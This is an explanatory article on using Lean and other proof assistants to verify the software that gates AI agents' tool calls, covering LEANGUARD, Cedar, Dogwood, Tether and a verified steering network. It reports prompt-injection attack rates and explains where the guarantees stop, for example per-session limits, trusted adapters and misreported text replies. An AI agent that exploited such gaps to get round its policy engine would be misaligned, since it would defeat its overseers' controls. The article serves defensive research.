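# What formal verification in dependently typed languages can guarantee about software that controls AI systems

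## What does it mean to prove a program correct in a dependently typed language?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a precise written statement of what it must do. Most of its well-known successes are outside AI, including an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols. More recently, researchers have applied it to control software, the ordinary software that stands between an AI model and its effects. An AI agent is a model that acts by calling tools, such as a payment service or a file system. The agent proposes an action, and control software determines whether and how it takes place. Common forms of control software include policy engines, which allow or deny each proposed action according to written rules; sandboxes, which limit the files and network addresses that an agent's code can reach; and the code around a neural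 network that steers a machine.

The proofs cover this surrounding software, not the neural network. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine written in Lean and limits its guarantee to the "execution boundary", the point at which a proposed tool call either runs or does not. Hidden instructions in a web page may still mislead the model into proposing a forbidden payment. The theorem guarantees only that the engine will block the payment, provided that the engine receives accurate information and every consequential call passes through it.

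### Types that mention values

Most programming languages sort values into types, such as numbers and strings of text. A type checker examines the program before it runs and rejects mistakes such as dividing a word by a number. In a dependently typed language, a type can also depend on a value. For example, `Vector Payment 3` is the type of lists of exactly three payments, and `Vector Payment n` is the type of lists of `n` payments, for any number `n`.

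Dependent types let a programmer state properties that ordinary types cannot express. For example, a function that returns the first payment in a list has nothing to return if the list is empty. In most languages, calling it with an empty list passes the type checker and fails when the program runs. A dependently typed version can require an argument of type `Vector Payment (n + 1)`, a list of `n + 1` payments. The empty list has length 0, and no natural number `n` makes `n + 1` equal to 0, so the checker rejects the call. Similarly, the type of a function that joins two lists can state that lists of length `m` and `n` produce one of length `m + n`. If the code drops an element, the result is too short and the checker rejects the code.

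### Propositions as types

Length is a modest property. The step from there to arbitrary mathematical statements rests on a correspondence between logic and programming whose history Wadler, in *Propositions as Types*, recounts. In 1934 the logician Haskell Curry observed that the type of any function can be read as a provable implication. William Howard extended the observation to the other parts of logic in a manuscript of 1969, and he proposed new types, now called dependent types, to correspond to "for all" and "there exists". Each proposition is a type, and a proof of the proposition is a program of that type:

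- A proof of "A and B" is a pair that holds a proof of A and a proof of B.
- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them, with a label for which one.
- A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "for every number n, P(n)" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof of P for that number. The type of the result mentions the argument, which is why this case needs dependent types.
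- The proposition False is a type with no values at all, and "not A" is a function from proofs of A to False.

For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a program that takes a pair and returns the same two items in the opposite order. To check the proof, a machine only has to confirm that the program has the right type. According to Lean's tutorial on theorem proving, the type checker makes no distinction between proving a theorem and defining a value of the corresponding type.

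### A payment check and its proof

Suppose an agent can spend money from a fixed budget. The policy engine contains a function that approves a request only if the total stays within the budget. In Lean, the function and the requirement on it look like this:

```lean
def approve (budget spent request : Nat) : Bool :=
  if spent + request ≤ budget then true else false

def WithinBudget : Prop :=
  ∀ budget spent request : Nat,
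    approve budget spent request = true → spent + request ≤ budget
```

`Nat` is the type of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), `Bool` is the type with the two values true and false, and `Prop` is the type of propositions. `WithinBudget` is the specification, the formal statement of what the program must do. It requires that, for every budget, amount already spent and request, if `approve` returns true, then the amount spent plus the request is at most the budget.

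With a budget of 100 and 60 already spent, a request for 30 gives a total of 90 and the function returns true. A request for 70 would give 130, and the function returns false. (Sankar and colleagues use the same figures to explain a further feature, a search for a permitted variant of a denied call: where the task allows a smaller amount, the search can replace the 70 with 40, which uses up the budget exactly.)

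Those two calls agree with the specification, but they do not prove it. To prove it, take any three numbers and assume that `approve` returned true for them. The function contains a single "if", so there are two cases. If the test succeeded, the amount spent plus the request is at most the budget, which is exactly the claim. If the test failed, the function returned false, which contradicts the assumption, so this case cannot arise. The proof does not depend on the numbers 100, 60, 30 or 70.

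The proof is itself a program. It is a function that takes three numbers and a proof that `approve` returned true for them, and it returns a proof that the total is within the budget. Given 100, 60 and 30, and a proof that `approve` returned true for them, it returns a proof that 90 is at most 100. Nobody can run it on 100, 60 and 70, because `approve` returns false for those numbers and so there is no proof to pass as the fourth argument.

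A programmer can also put the specification into the return type, so that the function returns each result with a proof that it meets the specification. For example, `nextOdd` in Lean's reference manual takes a number and returns a number with a proof that the result is odd and equals either the input or the input plus one. It returns 5 for both 4 and 5. The proof again handles the two branches of an "if" separately.

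A proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong or too weak. A function that refuses every request satisfies `WithinBudget`, since it never returns true. To exclude it, the specification must also require `approve` to return true whenever the total is within the budget. Strict denial can make agents much less useful in practice. In one test, Sankar and colleagues gave the engine permission to read records but not to change them. The success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks, which use hostile instructions to try to take over the agent, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

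The choice of number type matters too. If the programmer had used integers, a request for −50 would pass the test, and a ledger that recorded it would show 10 spent instead of 60. The same proof would still go through, but the agent could spend 50 more units. Lean's guide to validating proofs treats whether a proof is valid and what its theorem means as separate questions, and only the first can be answered mechanically.

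### From source text to running program

The proof above is in English, but in practice the programmer writes a formal version, which several programs then process. Lean's language reference describes the sequence, and the other languages follow broadly similar ones. The table lists the steps for the payment check and what a user must take on trust at each.

| Step | What happens | Checked or trusted |
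|---|---|---|
| Specification | A person writes the requirement as a type | Trusted: only a careful reader can compare it with the intention |
| Parsing and elaboration | Lean expands shorthand and fills in omitted detail, for instance that `+` here means addition of natural numbers | The kernel checks the resulting definitions and proofs, but not whether they match what the author meant |
| Proof search | Programs called tactics construct the proof, often from brief hints | Checked: the kernel examines whatever they produce |
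| Kernel check | The kernel confirms that the proof has the type the theorem demands | Trusted, though an independent checker can repeat the work |
| Compilation | Lean's compiler translates the function into C, and a C compiler turns that into machine code | Trusted |
| Execution | The operating system and the hardware run the machine code | Trusted |

The kernel, the part of a proof assistant that checks finished proofs, is deliberately small. Tactics may be large and complicated, but they only build a proof, which a compact type checker then verifies. Rocq's manual calls this separation the de Bruijn criterion. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot make a correct kernel accept a bad one. The same holds when an AI model writes the proof. *Tether* (2026), which presents another policy engine for agents, uses a language model to try to write its Lean proofs, and the model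 needs no more trust than any other tactic. A bug in Lean's kernel, which is written in C++, could cause it to accept a false theorem. The Lean project therefore encourages independent versions, and some exist in Rust and in Lean itself.

Lean's kernel and compiler do not always receive the same version of a function. When a function calls itself, the compiler receives it as the programmer wrote it, while the kernel receives a translation into more basic operations. Lean proves equations that relate the translation to the original definition, but the kernel never examines the machine code. A theorem about `approve` is therefore about a mathematical function, and whether the executable behaves like that function depends on the compiler.

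The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not itself establish. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, relying on a proof requires trusting Lean's logic, the checker, and the hardware and operating system it runs on. Relying on the compiled program also requires trusting Lean's compiler, the C compiler, and any code that a programmer has told the compiler to substitute for a function.

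A deployed system adds more trusted parts to the list. *Agenra* (2026) describes a policy engine with a verified core in Lean, and lists as trusted the Python code that carries calls to the core, the declared sources of data, the verdicts of scanners and the behaviour of external tools. The engine also relies on human reviewers. It confirms that an approval exists and uses it up, but does not assess whether the reviewer judged well. The payment check likewise depends on accurate inputs. If an out-of-date ledger shows 60 spent when the true figure is 90, `approve` accepts a request for 30 and the real total reaches 120, although the theorem still holds for the numbers the function received.

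### Soundness and the proof of False

All of this depends on the checker accepting only valid proofs. A logic or checker is sound if it accepts no proof of a false statement. The usual way to test for unsoundness is to look for an accepted proof of False, the type that represents a contradiction. False has no values, so a sound system should contain no proof of it. Lean's reference lists the absence of such a proof among the features of its logic, provided that no axioms are used, which are statements the system accepts without proof.

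The qualification matters because any statement follows from a contradiction, so a single proof of False would undermine every other guarantee. Lean has this rule built in, and ordinary proofs use it, as the proof about `approve` did to dismiss the impossible case. But Lean's tutorial also shows that adding an axiom that False holds makes it possible to prove, one line later, that 1 equals 0. With the same axiom, a programmer could prove that a function which approves every payment satisfies `WithinBudget`. The kernel would accept the proof, even though the function would still approve a request for 70 against a remaining budget of 40.

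Axioms can be safe to use, depending on which ones a proof relies on and whether they are consistent with one another. `nextOdd` uses three axioms but still compiles, because they occur only in its proof.

### Partial and total correctness, safety and liveness

`WithinBudget` restricts which answers `approve` may return, but it would not restrict a program that never returned one. Computer scientists therefore distinguish partial correctness (if the program returns an answer, the answer is right) from total correctness (the program also always returns an answer). Suppose `approve` had to compute the amount spent by following a chain of past payments, each with a reference to the one before. If a corrupted record referred to itself, the program would loop forever. It would be useless, but still partially correct, because it would never approve anything beyond the budget.

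A total function returns a result of its stated type for every input. The version of `approve` above is total because it performs one addition and one comparison and then stops. If a function calls itself, Lean either requires a proof that it terminates or hides its definition from the kernel, because unrestricted recursion could make the logic inconsistent. A theorem about a total function comes close to total correctness without further work, although the compiled program can still run out of memory or take too long to be useful.

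Control software usually handles a long series of requests, and the properties of such programs are commonly divided into safety and liveness. A safety property is a claim that something bad never happens, for instance that spending never exceeds the budget. A liveness property is a claim that something required eventually happens, for instance that every request eventually receives a decision. A finite record of events is enough to show that a safety property has failed, because the failure happens at a definite moment. Without a deadline, no finite record can refute the claim that a decision will eventually come, because it could still come later. Partial correctness is a safety property, and termination is a liveness property.

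The standard method for safety is induction over the sequence of events. Assume the ledger starts at zero, every approved payment adds its amount to the ledger, and a refused payment leaves it unchanged. Spending is within the budget at the start. If it is within the budget before a request, it is still within the budget after it, because either the engine refused and nothing changed, or it approved and `WithinBudget` applies. So spending is within the budget after any number of requests. In the example, the payment of 30 takes the ledger from 60 to 90, and the refusal of 70 leaves it at 90. *Tether* uses the same technique on a more demanding policy, with theorems that cover action sequences of any length. Among other properties, it checks whether data marked as secret can reach the agent's context, the text the model works from.

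### How the languages differ, and how a proof differs from a test

Dependently typed languages share the ideas above but serve different purposes. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 to combine a small kernel with strong automation. Its users write both mathematics and ordinary programs in it. Rocq, formerly Coq, is an older proof assistant that has long been used to verify software, including CompCert, a compiler for C. Agda programmers mostly write proofs directly as programs instead of calling tactics. Idris is primarily a general-purpose programming language, with dependent types intended for everyday code. F* is designed for program verification and sends many proof obligations to an automatic solver, so its trusted computing base includes the solver.

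A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what the tester expects. Two tests of `approve` cover two combinations of its three inputs. If each input were a 64-bit number, there would be 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, combinations, and no test suite could try more than a tiny fraction of them. The proof covers them all, as well as numbers of any larger size. This includes the edge cases that nobody thought to test, as Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction*.

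Proofs have so far taken a great deal of work. Kleppmann cites seL4, a verified operating system kernel that had 8,700 lines of C as of 2009. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. He expects AI systems that write proofs to reduce this effort sharply, after which the hard part will be stating the right specification. Tests will still be useful then, because they run the compiled program on a real machine with the real ledger. They can therefore expose a compiler fault or a stale balance, whereas a proof about `approve` assumes that the compiler is correct and the balance is current.

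## What has been proved about software that controls AI systems?

The function `approve` makes a single comparison. Working policy engines make the same kind of decision, but they use a database, a record of what the agent has already done and dozens of written rules. Researchers have proved theorems about several such engines. Most of these theorems establish that, given certain facts and rules, the engine allows only what the rules allow. The engines differ in what their rules can express and in whether the proof is about the program that actually runs.

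### How LEANGUARD reaches a decision

LEANGUARD, the policy engine that Sankar and colleagues wrote in Lean, sits between an agent and its tools. The program that hosts the agent intercepts each proposed call and treats it as untrusted data. An adapter then takes a snapshot of the real database and derives the facts that the policy needs, such as who owns an order. The agent cannot supply these facts. If it claims that the customer has already agreed to a purchase, or passes on a web page containing that claim, the claim has no effect, because the engine looks only for a confirmation record that the host created. Each record covers one exact action with its arguments, and the engine accepts it only once.

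A policy can contain three kinds of rule:

- A permit places an action in an authorized class. If no permit holds, the engine denies the call.
- A requirement adds a condition that must also hold, for instance that the customer owns the order.
- A forbid blocks an action even if a permit holds and every requirement is met.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to exchange an item, and the agent calls the exchange tool straight away. The permit for that tool and the ownership requirement both hold. But the customer must also have confirmed this exact exchange, so the engine denies the call. Once the customer confirms on a trusted screen, the agent can send the same call again and the engine allows it.

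Rules can also refer to the past. PREVIOUS means that a condition held at the preceding relevant event, ONCE means that a matching event occurred earlier, and SINCE means that a condition has held continuously since a particular event. A policy author can limit each operator to a time window, or to events that share a customer, a conversation or a resource. A rule such as "read the order before changing it" needs the limit to a shared resource, because otherwise reading one order would allow the agent to change any other.

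Missing data needs separate treatment. Suppose a forbid blocks refunds on frozen accounts, and the database has no status for the account in question. An engine that read the gap as "not frozen" would pay the refund. LEANGUARD distinguishes a rule that evaluates to false from a rule that fails to evaluate, and it denies the call if any relevant rule fails. The complete decision is:

```
D(c) = allow  ⇔  (∃ p ∈ Permits.        p(c))
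               ∧ (∀ r ∈ Requirements.   r(c))
               ∧ (∀ f ∈ Forbids.      ¬ f(c))
               ∧ ErrorFree(c)
```

Here `c` is the context of the decision, which consists of the proposed call, the facts from the adapter and the recorded history. The three sets contain the policy rules that apply to that context. In words, at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds and nothing failed to evaluate.

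Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of a policy separately from the engine, in LeanLTL, a Lean library for temporal logic. If the engine's own code defined "ONCE" and "SINCE", a proof that the engine follows this formula would mean little. Temporal logic usually describes the future, with operators such as "eventually" and "until", so Sankar and colleagues list the history with the newest event first. Moving forward along the list then means going back in time, so ONCE becomes "eventually" and SINCE becomes "until". They prove that, for every formula and every history, the engine's evaluator returns true exactly when the LeanLTL version is true, and they extend the result from single formulas to the whole decision.

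By Theorem 1 (admission soundness), for every policy and every context, if LEANGUARD returns "allow", the context satisfies the LeanLTL reading of the formula above. The runtime passes a call to its tool only after LEANGUARD returns "allow". Lean checks the proofs when it builds the policy, so the engine constructs no proof for individual calls. A script also rejects any theorem that depends on an unfinished proof or a nonstandard axiom.

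The theorem assumes that the adapter reports the true state of the database and that every consequential call passes through the monitor. The proof does not cover how a free-form conversation is converted into a record of consent, so an engine with a perfect decision procedure can still act on consent that nobody gave.

The design also handles calls whose outcome is still unknown. The runtime records each tool call before running it. If a payment times out and the agent tries again, the first attempt already counts, so a rule that allows the payment only once blocks the second.

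### How guarded agents performed

The theorem does not guarantee that a guarded agent remains useful, so Sankar and colleagues tested this with five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on τ²-bench. In this benchmark, an agent serves a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a telephone company under a written policy. The researchers formalized the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce, as 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines of Lean. A language model drafted the Lean definitions, and people reviewed and corrected them.

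Each model attempted 278 tasks without a guard, again with a guard that only reported blocking a call, and a third time with a guard that also named the broken rule and gave a hint. In the 1,390 unguarded runs, at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids went through and changed the database. Seventeen of them broke a rule about the order of events, such as cancelling a flight before looking up the booking, and 14 broke a rule about the current state. The number may be higher, because replaying an unguarded conversation cannot show whether the customer had consented. With the guard, no forbidden call went through. The guard stopped 1,702 calls across both sets of guarded runs, 72 of them because of faults in the adapter or infrastructure.

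The zero is weaker experimental evidence than it looks, because the guard runs only calls that it has allowed, and the researchers measured violations against the same Lean rules. The replay shows that the unproved machinery around the decision worked as intended. The same caveat applies to the comparison with two other guards, ToolSafe and Progent, because neither was working from LEANGUARD's Lean rules. Executed violations occurred in 1.6% of runs with ToolSafe and 2.6% with Progent, compared with 2.0% with no guard, and neither difference was statistically significant.

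Agents completed slightly fewer tasks on τ²-bench with a guard. They completed 72.7% without one, 68.9% when denials came without explanations, and 70.9% when denials came with them. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant. Almost all of the decrease was in the shop tasks.

The larger loss in usefulness was on DTap, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, where the read-only guard cut the success rate of direct attacks to 5.9% and that of legitimate tasks to 12.5%. Legitimate tasks failed mainly because agents had no permission to write, so an agent asked to book a trip could not do it. Success on legitimate travel tasks fell from 66.6% to zero. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely need to change a record, their success rate stayed at about 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

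The logs support this explanation. The guard turned 1,918 legitimate cases from success into failure. In 992, it first refused to register a patient, which made the later medical steps impossible, and in another 810 it first refused some other unauthorized write. Only 103 failed first on an evaluation error of the kind `ErrorFree` excludes. A policy that allowed ordinary writes would restore much of the lost usefulness but would probably also let more attacks succeed. Sankar and colleagues say the read-only figures overstate the protection such a policy would give.

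In the 289 attack episodes that succeeded despite the guard, LEANGUARD allowed no tool calls that changed anything. The harm was in the text of the agent's replies, such as a misreported bill or a manipulated diagnosis, and a theorem about tool calls does not apply to that text.

When LEANGUARD denies a call, it can search for a permitted variant, and it returns each result with a kernel-checked proof. In a replay of the τ²-bench runs, the search repaired 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong arguments, with a median time of 2 milliseconds. Most repairs redirected a refund to the order's original payment method. The search ran only after the runs had finished, so the agents never received these suggestions, and the effect on their success is unknown.

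### Why a judge still found violations

Sankar and colleagues also asked a language model to read the τ²-bench conversations and flag any executed call that broke the original plain-English policy. It flagged 9.7% of unguarded episodes and 5.6% of those with bare denials. LEANGUARD had allowed every executed call in the latter group, so none of them broke a formal rule.

The flagged episodes contain 85 disputed calls. In 48 of them, the Lean policy has a relevant rule, and the judge and the engine gave different verdicts on whether the agent had complied with it. In 33 of these, the engine had a matching confirmation on record, but the judge, which was given only the dialogue, concluded that the customer had not agreed. In the other 15, the engine used facts that the judge was not given, such as a record that a customer who wanted roaming was abroad.

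Another 35 calls involve behaviour that the Lean policy has no rule for. For example, the agent transferred the customer to a human too early, or took an action without consent where the Lean policy doesn't require it. Some of these are gaps in the formalization. Others, such as the order in which the agent handled a customer's requests, don't break any rule in the English policy either. The last two calls only read data.

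Some of the disagreements about consent came from errors by the language model that simulated the confirmation screen, not from the judge. An audit of the runs with explanations, where the judge flagged 6.5% of episodes, found approvals that the simulator had generated wrongly, including one that dropped the customer's limit on the payment. In such a case the theorem still held, because a confirmation was on record, but the assumption of faithful observations failed. The judge also has weaknesses, since it was the largest of the five models under test and graded its own episodes along with the rest.

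### Cedar and its proved twin

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses a different arrangement in a commercial product. Its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between agents and the remote tools they call. Once a customer attaches a policy engine to it, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. The policies are written in Cedar, an open-source language AWS designed for authorization in general.

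A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action by a given user on a given resource, under stated conditions. One of AWS's examples allows a bulk discount if the customer has platinum status and orders at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. The customer's status comes from a login token that the AI model cannot alter. The model supplies the number of items in its tool call, so the policy can restrict that number but cannot establish that the customer wanted it.

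Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain that the team wrote the core of the language twice. The production version is in Rust, a mainstream programming language. The other is a short executable version in Lean, which serves as the specification. It omits optimizations, detailed error messages and the parser (the component that reads policy text), and takes 1,673 lines against 15,693 in Rust. The team proved seven properties of the Lean version:

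- If any forbid policy is satisfied, the decision is to deny.
- If no permit policy is satisfied, the decision is to deny.
- If the decision is to allow, some permit policy was satisfied.
- Neither the order of the policies nor duplicates among them affect the decision.
- To save time, Cedar can evaluate only the policies relevant to a request, and the decision is the same as with the full set.
- If Cedar's validator accepts a policy, evaluating the policy never causes a type error, such as a comparison between a user and a number.
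- Every function terminates.

The last property applies to each individual decision but not to the service around it, which answers requests in an endless loop. The property about the validator was the hardest to prove, and the validator accounts for 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof.

The validator's property matters because Cedar treats errors differently from LEANGUARD. If a Cedar policy fails to evaluate, the engine ignores it and decides using the others. Ignoring a permit is harmless, since it can only lead to more denials. But if a forbid contains a misspelled field name, the engine would silently ignore it, and the request it should have blocked could succeed. Validation catches the misspelling in advance if requests match the declared data types. The theorem about type errors does not cover arithmetic overflow, which *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) lists as another source of error.

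None of the seven theorems is about the Rust code that makes the real decisions. The team compares the Rust and Lean versions by differential testing, in which a program generates millions of random policies, data sets and requests, runs both versions on each and reports any difference. The tests run daily for six hours per test target. According to the Lean project, AWS releases a new version of Cedar only if the Lean version, its proofs and these tests are up to date.

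Using many random inputs does not guarantee a thorough test. A policy generated independently of the data would usually mention users and fields that do not exist, so the test would mostly check error handling. The generator therefore first creates a set of data types, then data that fits them, and then policies and requests that refer to that data. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions it produced in a typical run were just the word `true` or `false`. A later generator reduced the share to 9.7%.

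Disselkoen and colleagues report which bugs each method found:

- The proofs exposed four bugs in the validator. One was an infinite loop on certain inputs, which came to light because Lean demands a proof that every recursive function terminates.
- Differential testing found 10. Some were in the Rust code, including a fault in an external package for reading internet addresses, which the team eventually replaced. At least one was in the Lean version, which wrongly rejected the valid address `::`. In another case the two versions measured the length of a string in different units, and the designers dropped the feature because it would have confused users too.
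- Property-based testing found 11. This method checks the Rust code alone against a general rule, for instance that printing a policy and reading it back yields the same policy. It is the main check on the parser, which has no counterpart in Lean.

The team also lists nine bugs that the random tests missed. One was the infinite loop, which the tests missed because they were extremely unlikely to generate an input that triggered it. Another was an error in the Rust implementation of `in`, the operator that tests whether a user belongs to a group or a resource to a category. Many policies depend on that operator, and the theorems about the Lean version still held while the Rust code was wrong. The guarantee for the deployed engine is therefore a proof about the design, together with strong but incomplete evidence that the code follows it.

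AWS could have avoided this gap by compiling and deploying the Lean version. Disselkoen and colleagues give practical reasons for not doing so. Few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and engineers investigating a production failure would have to trace generated C code back to its Lean source. C also offers no protection against memory errors, so a bug in Lean's compiler could become a security hole.

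### What a language without loops makes possible

Cedar has no loops and keeps no state between requests. According to AWS, this means every evaluation ends and usually takes time proportional to the size of the input. These restrictions also make it possible to analyse a policy before any agent uses it. A program can translate each policy into a logical formula and pass it to an SMT solver, which searches for values that make the formula true or proves that there are none.

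For example, the analysis compares two sets of policies by searching for a request that one set allows and the other denies. If the solver shows that no such request exists, the two sets are equivalent. AWS gives the example of a policy that blocks bulk discounts on limited-edition products. An administrator adds the condition that the order must also exceed 200 units. The policy now blocks fewer orders, even though the added condition looks stricter, and an order for 73 limited-edition items gets the discount. The analysis reports that the new policy is more permissive.

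These answers are only useful if the translation into logic is right. Torlak proved in Lean that it is, for five analyses that check:

- whether a policy set denies every request;
- whether it allows every request;
- whether one set allows everything that another allows;
- whether two sets are equivalent;
- whether two sets have no allowed request in common.

The theorems assume that the solver is correct and that the data is well formed, with no references to missing users or resources. Under those assumptions the analyses are sound, so if they find that a policy denies everything, it does. They are also complete, so any counterexample they produce is a real request that the policy allows. Completeness was difficult to achieve because a solver's answer may describe an impossible situation, such as a category that contains itself. Torlak wrote and verified a procedure that repairs the answer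 and extracts a finite, consistent example. The framework took 2,239 lines of code, 21,747 lines of proof and 663 hours of work. Once it existed, Torlak could model and verify all five analyses in about one working day.

Here, too, the production service runs a Rust translation, and the verified Lean version acts as the reference in daily differential tests.

AgentCore uses such analysis when administrators describe a policy in ordinary language. A language model writes the Cedar version, and the analysis flags policies that grant everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. For example, it would flag a refund policy that requires the customer to have both gold and platinum status. The analysis can't detect when a consistent policy differs from what the administrator meant.

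### Rules about earlier actions

Because Cedar evaluates each request separately, it cannot express a limit on an agent's total spending or a rule that an action needs prior approval. In summer 2026 AWS released Dogwood, a language that adds such conditions, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. The new conditions can depend on whether an event occurred within a time window, how often it occurred, or the sum of a set of amounts. An interpreter computes these results from a log of events and adds them to the request, which Cedar then evaluates as before.

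An example policy in AWS's *Temporal policies*, the documentation for AgentCore, allows an agent to sell shares only if someone approved the sale within the past hour. The approval must be for the same stock and number of shares.

However, Cedar's analysis tools do not support the new conditions, so the checks for equivalence and conflict described above cannot be run on a policy set that contains one. AWS made Dogwood a separate language for this reason. InfoQ mentions no proof about how Dogwood evaluates history, whereas Sankar and colleagues proved that LEANGUARD's past-time operators match an independent definition.

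Conditions about history are also easy to get wrong. AWS gives the example of a $5,000 cap on transfers. An agent sends three requests for $2,000 at almost the same moment. A policy that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished. Changing one word so that the policy adds up requests instead makes it deny the third. LEANGUARD avoids this problem by recording each call before its tool runs.

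AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and the program that sends the requests chooses the session's identifier. AWS warns that a new session starts a new count, so a limit of ten calls applies per session, not per caller. Even a perfectly verified evaluator would enforce only the limit as written, on the log it received. The published Dogwood interpreter is only for experiments, and anyone who builds a production version has to ensure that timestamps are trustworthy and events are authentic.

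*Tether* records history differently, as security labels that it updates after each permitted action. Its Lean proofs establish, among other things, that a denied action leaves these labels unchanged. Its guarantees depend on the correctness of the operating system, the sandbox, the component that infers what each command did, and Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime.

### Steering a car in a crosswind

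Policy engines treat the AI model as an unknown and check what it proposes. When a neural network steers a machine directly, there may be no separate check, so a safety proof would need a fact about the network itself. In 2022 Matthew Daggitt, Wen Kokke and colleagues presented Vehicle, a language for stating such facts and combining them with an ordinary proof. In their example, a network steers a car along a straight road in a changing crosswind. The network has over 20,000 nodes, far fewer than a language model.

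The road extends 3 units to each side of its centre line. In each time step the wind can change by at most 1 unit, and the position sensor can be wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading *s* and the previous reading *t*, and its output *y* is a change in the car's sideways velocity. The requirement on the network is that, for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25,

```
−1.25 < y + 2s − t < 1.25
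```

The term 2*s* − *t* is the current reading plus the distance the car has just moved, so it estimates where the car would be after one more step without steering. Adding *y* gives the estimate with steering. For example, if the readings were 1 and then 1.5, the estimate without steering is 2, and the network must output something between −3.25 and −0.75.

Vehicle sends this requirement to Marabou, a solver designed for neural networks. Marabou can prove a claim about every possible pair of readings, but not about a journey of unlimited length. A proof assistant such as Agda can easily prove claims about such journeys by induction, but calculations over thousands of network weights would be difficult to do in it. Vehicle therefore also translates the requirement into Agda, where the network appears as an unknown function that satisfies it.

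The Agda proof shows that the car stays on the road after any number of steps. The sensor error affects the estimate by at most 0.75, because the current reading counts twice and the previous reading once. If the wind stayed the same, the car would therefore be less than 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 units from the centre after the next step. A change in the wind can add at most 1, so the car stays within 3. The next sensor reading is then within 3.25, so the solver's result applies again and the argument repeats. The base case is that the car starts at rest on the centre line with no wind.

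Agda accepts the solver's recorded result without rechecking it, so a bug in Marabou or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the theorem. The proof also assumes that real winds and sensors stay within the stated limits, and it uses exact numbers, while a computer runs the network with rounding.

### The systems compared

| System | What the theorem says | Main assumptions | Is the proved code the code that runs? |
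|---|---|---|---|
| LEANGUARD | Every call that the engine allows satisfies the policy, including its rules about the past | The adapter reports the true state, and every consequential call passes through the monitor | Yes for the decision procedure, after compilation; the adapter has no proof |
| Cedar's authorization engine and validator | Seven properties, including that a satisfied forbid always leads to denial | The Rust code agrees with the Lean version on inputs that no test has tried | No; a separate Rust program runs, and daily tests compare it with the Lean version |
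| Cedar's policy analyses (SymCert) | Five analyses give no false assurances and no false counterexamples | The solver is correct and the data is well formed | No; a Rust translation runs, with the Lean version as the reference for tests |
| Dogwood | None reported for its conditions on history | The event log is complete and authentic, and sessions match the activity that the rule should limit | Does not apply |
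| *Tether* | General properties of the policy engine, including that a denied action leaves its state unchanged | The sandbox works and the system correctly infers what each command did | Yes in the prototype, where Lean executes the policies directly |
| Vehicle's steering example | The car never leaves the road | The solver is correct, and the wind, the sensor and the car behave as modelled | Partly; the solver examines the actual network, but the Agda proof is about a mathematical model of the car |

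## Why does unrestricted recursion undermine a proof?

In a language that puts no limit on recursion, one line of code is enough to prove False. The example below uses Lean's notation, although Lean itself rejects the first definition:

```lean
def loop : False := loop

def allows (call : Call) : Bool := true

theorem neverAllowsForbidden :
    ∀ call : Call, Forbidden call → allows call = false :=
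  fun call isForbidden => False.elim loop
```

`Call` is the type of tool calls that an agent can propose, and `Forbidden call` is the proposition that the policy forbids that call. The engine, `allows`, permits everything. The theorem nevertheless states that it never permits a forbidden call, much like the result that the Cedar team proved about forbid policies. A checker that ignored termination would accept the proof in four steps:

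1. The declared type of `loop` is False. To check the definition, the checker has to confirm that the right-hand side has the same type. The right-hand side is `loop`, so it does.
2. `False.elim` is Lean's name for the rule that any statement follows from a contradiction. It needs a proof of False, and `loop` supplies one.
3. The theorem needs a function that takes a call and a proof that the policy forbids it, and returns a proof that `allows` returns false. `False.elim loop` has the required return type.
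4. All the types match, so the checker accepts the theorem.

The definition of `loop` would pass with any other declared type too, because nothing on the right-hand side depends on the type. The theorem's proof could even have been a reference to the theorem itself. The *Recursive Definitions* chapter of Lean's language reference gives such circular arguments as a reason for restricting recursion.

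The loop can look like ordinary code. A blog post from the Lean project describes a function `search` that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until a given test returns a result. If the test looks for a number whose square is 121, `search` returns 11. But according to its type, `search` returns a result for every test, including one that always fails. With such a test, the result can have any type, and the post uses this to prove that 1 = 0. A policy engine that tries rules in order until one matches could contain the same fault.

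A function that misses a case causes the same problem. In Idris's *Theorem Proving*, the function `hd` returns the first item of a list and has no rule for the empty list. The expression `hd []` can therefore have any type, including `Void`, Idris's name for False. A total function must therefore both cover every input and finish.

Even a loop with a harmless type can produce a contradiction if the logic treats its definition as an equation. *Total functional programming* (Seo, 2015) gives the example `loop n = 1 + loop n`, a function on integers. Setting n to 0 and subtracting `loop 0` from both sides gives 0 = 1.

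### Type-safe but inconsistent

A language that accepts `loop` can still be type-safe. Type safety means that no operation ever receives a value of the wrong type when a program runs, and `loop` satisfies this because it never produces a value. In an ordinary programming language, the type `Nat → Nat` means that if the function returns, it returns a natural number. A proof, however, must be an actual value of the type that corresponds to the proposition, and an endless computation never produces one.

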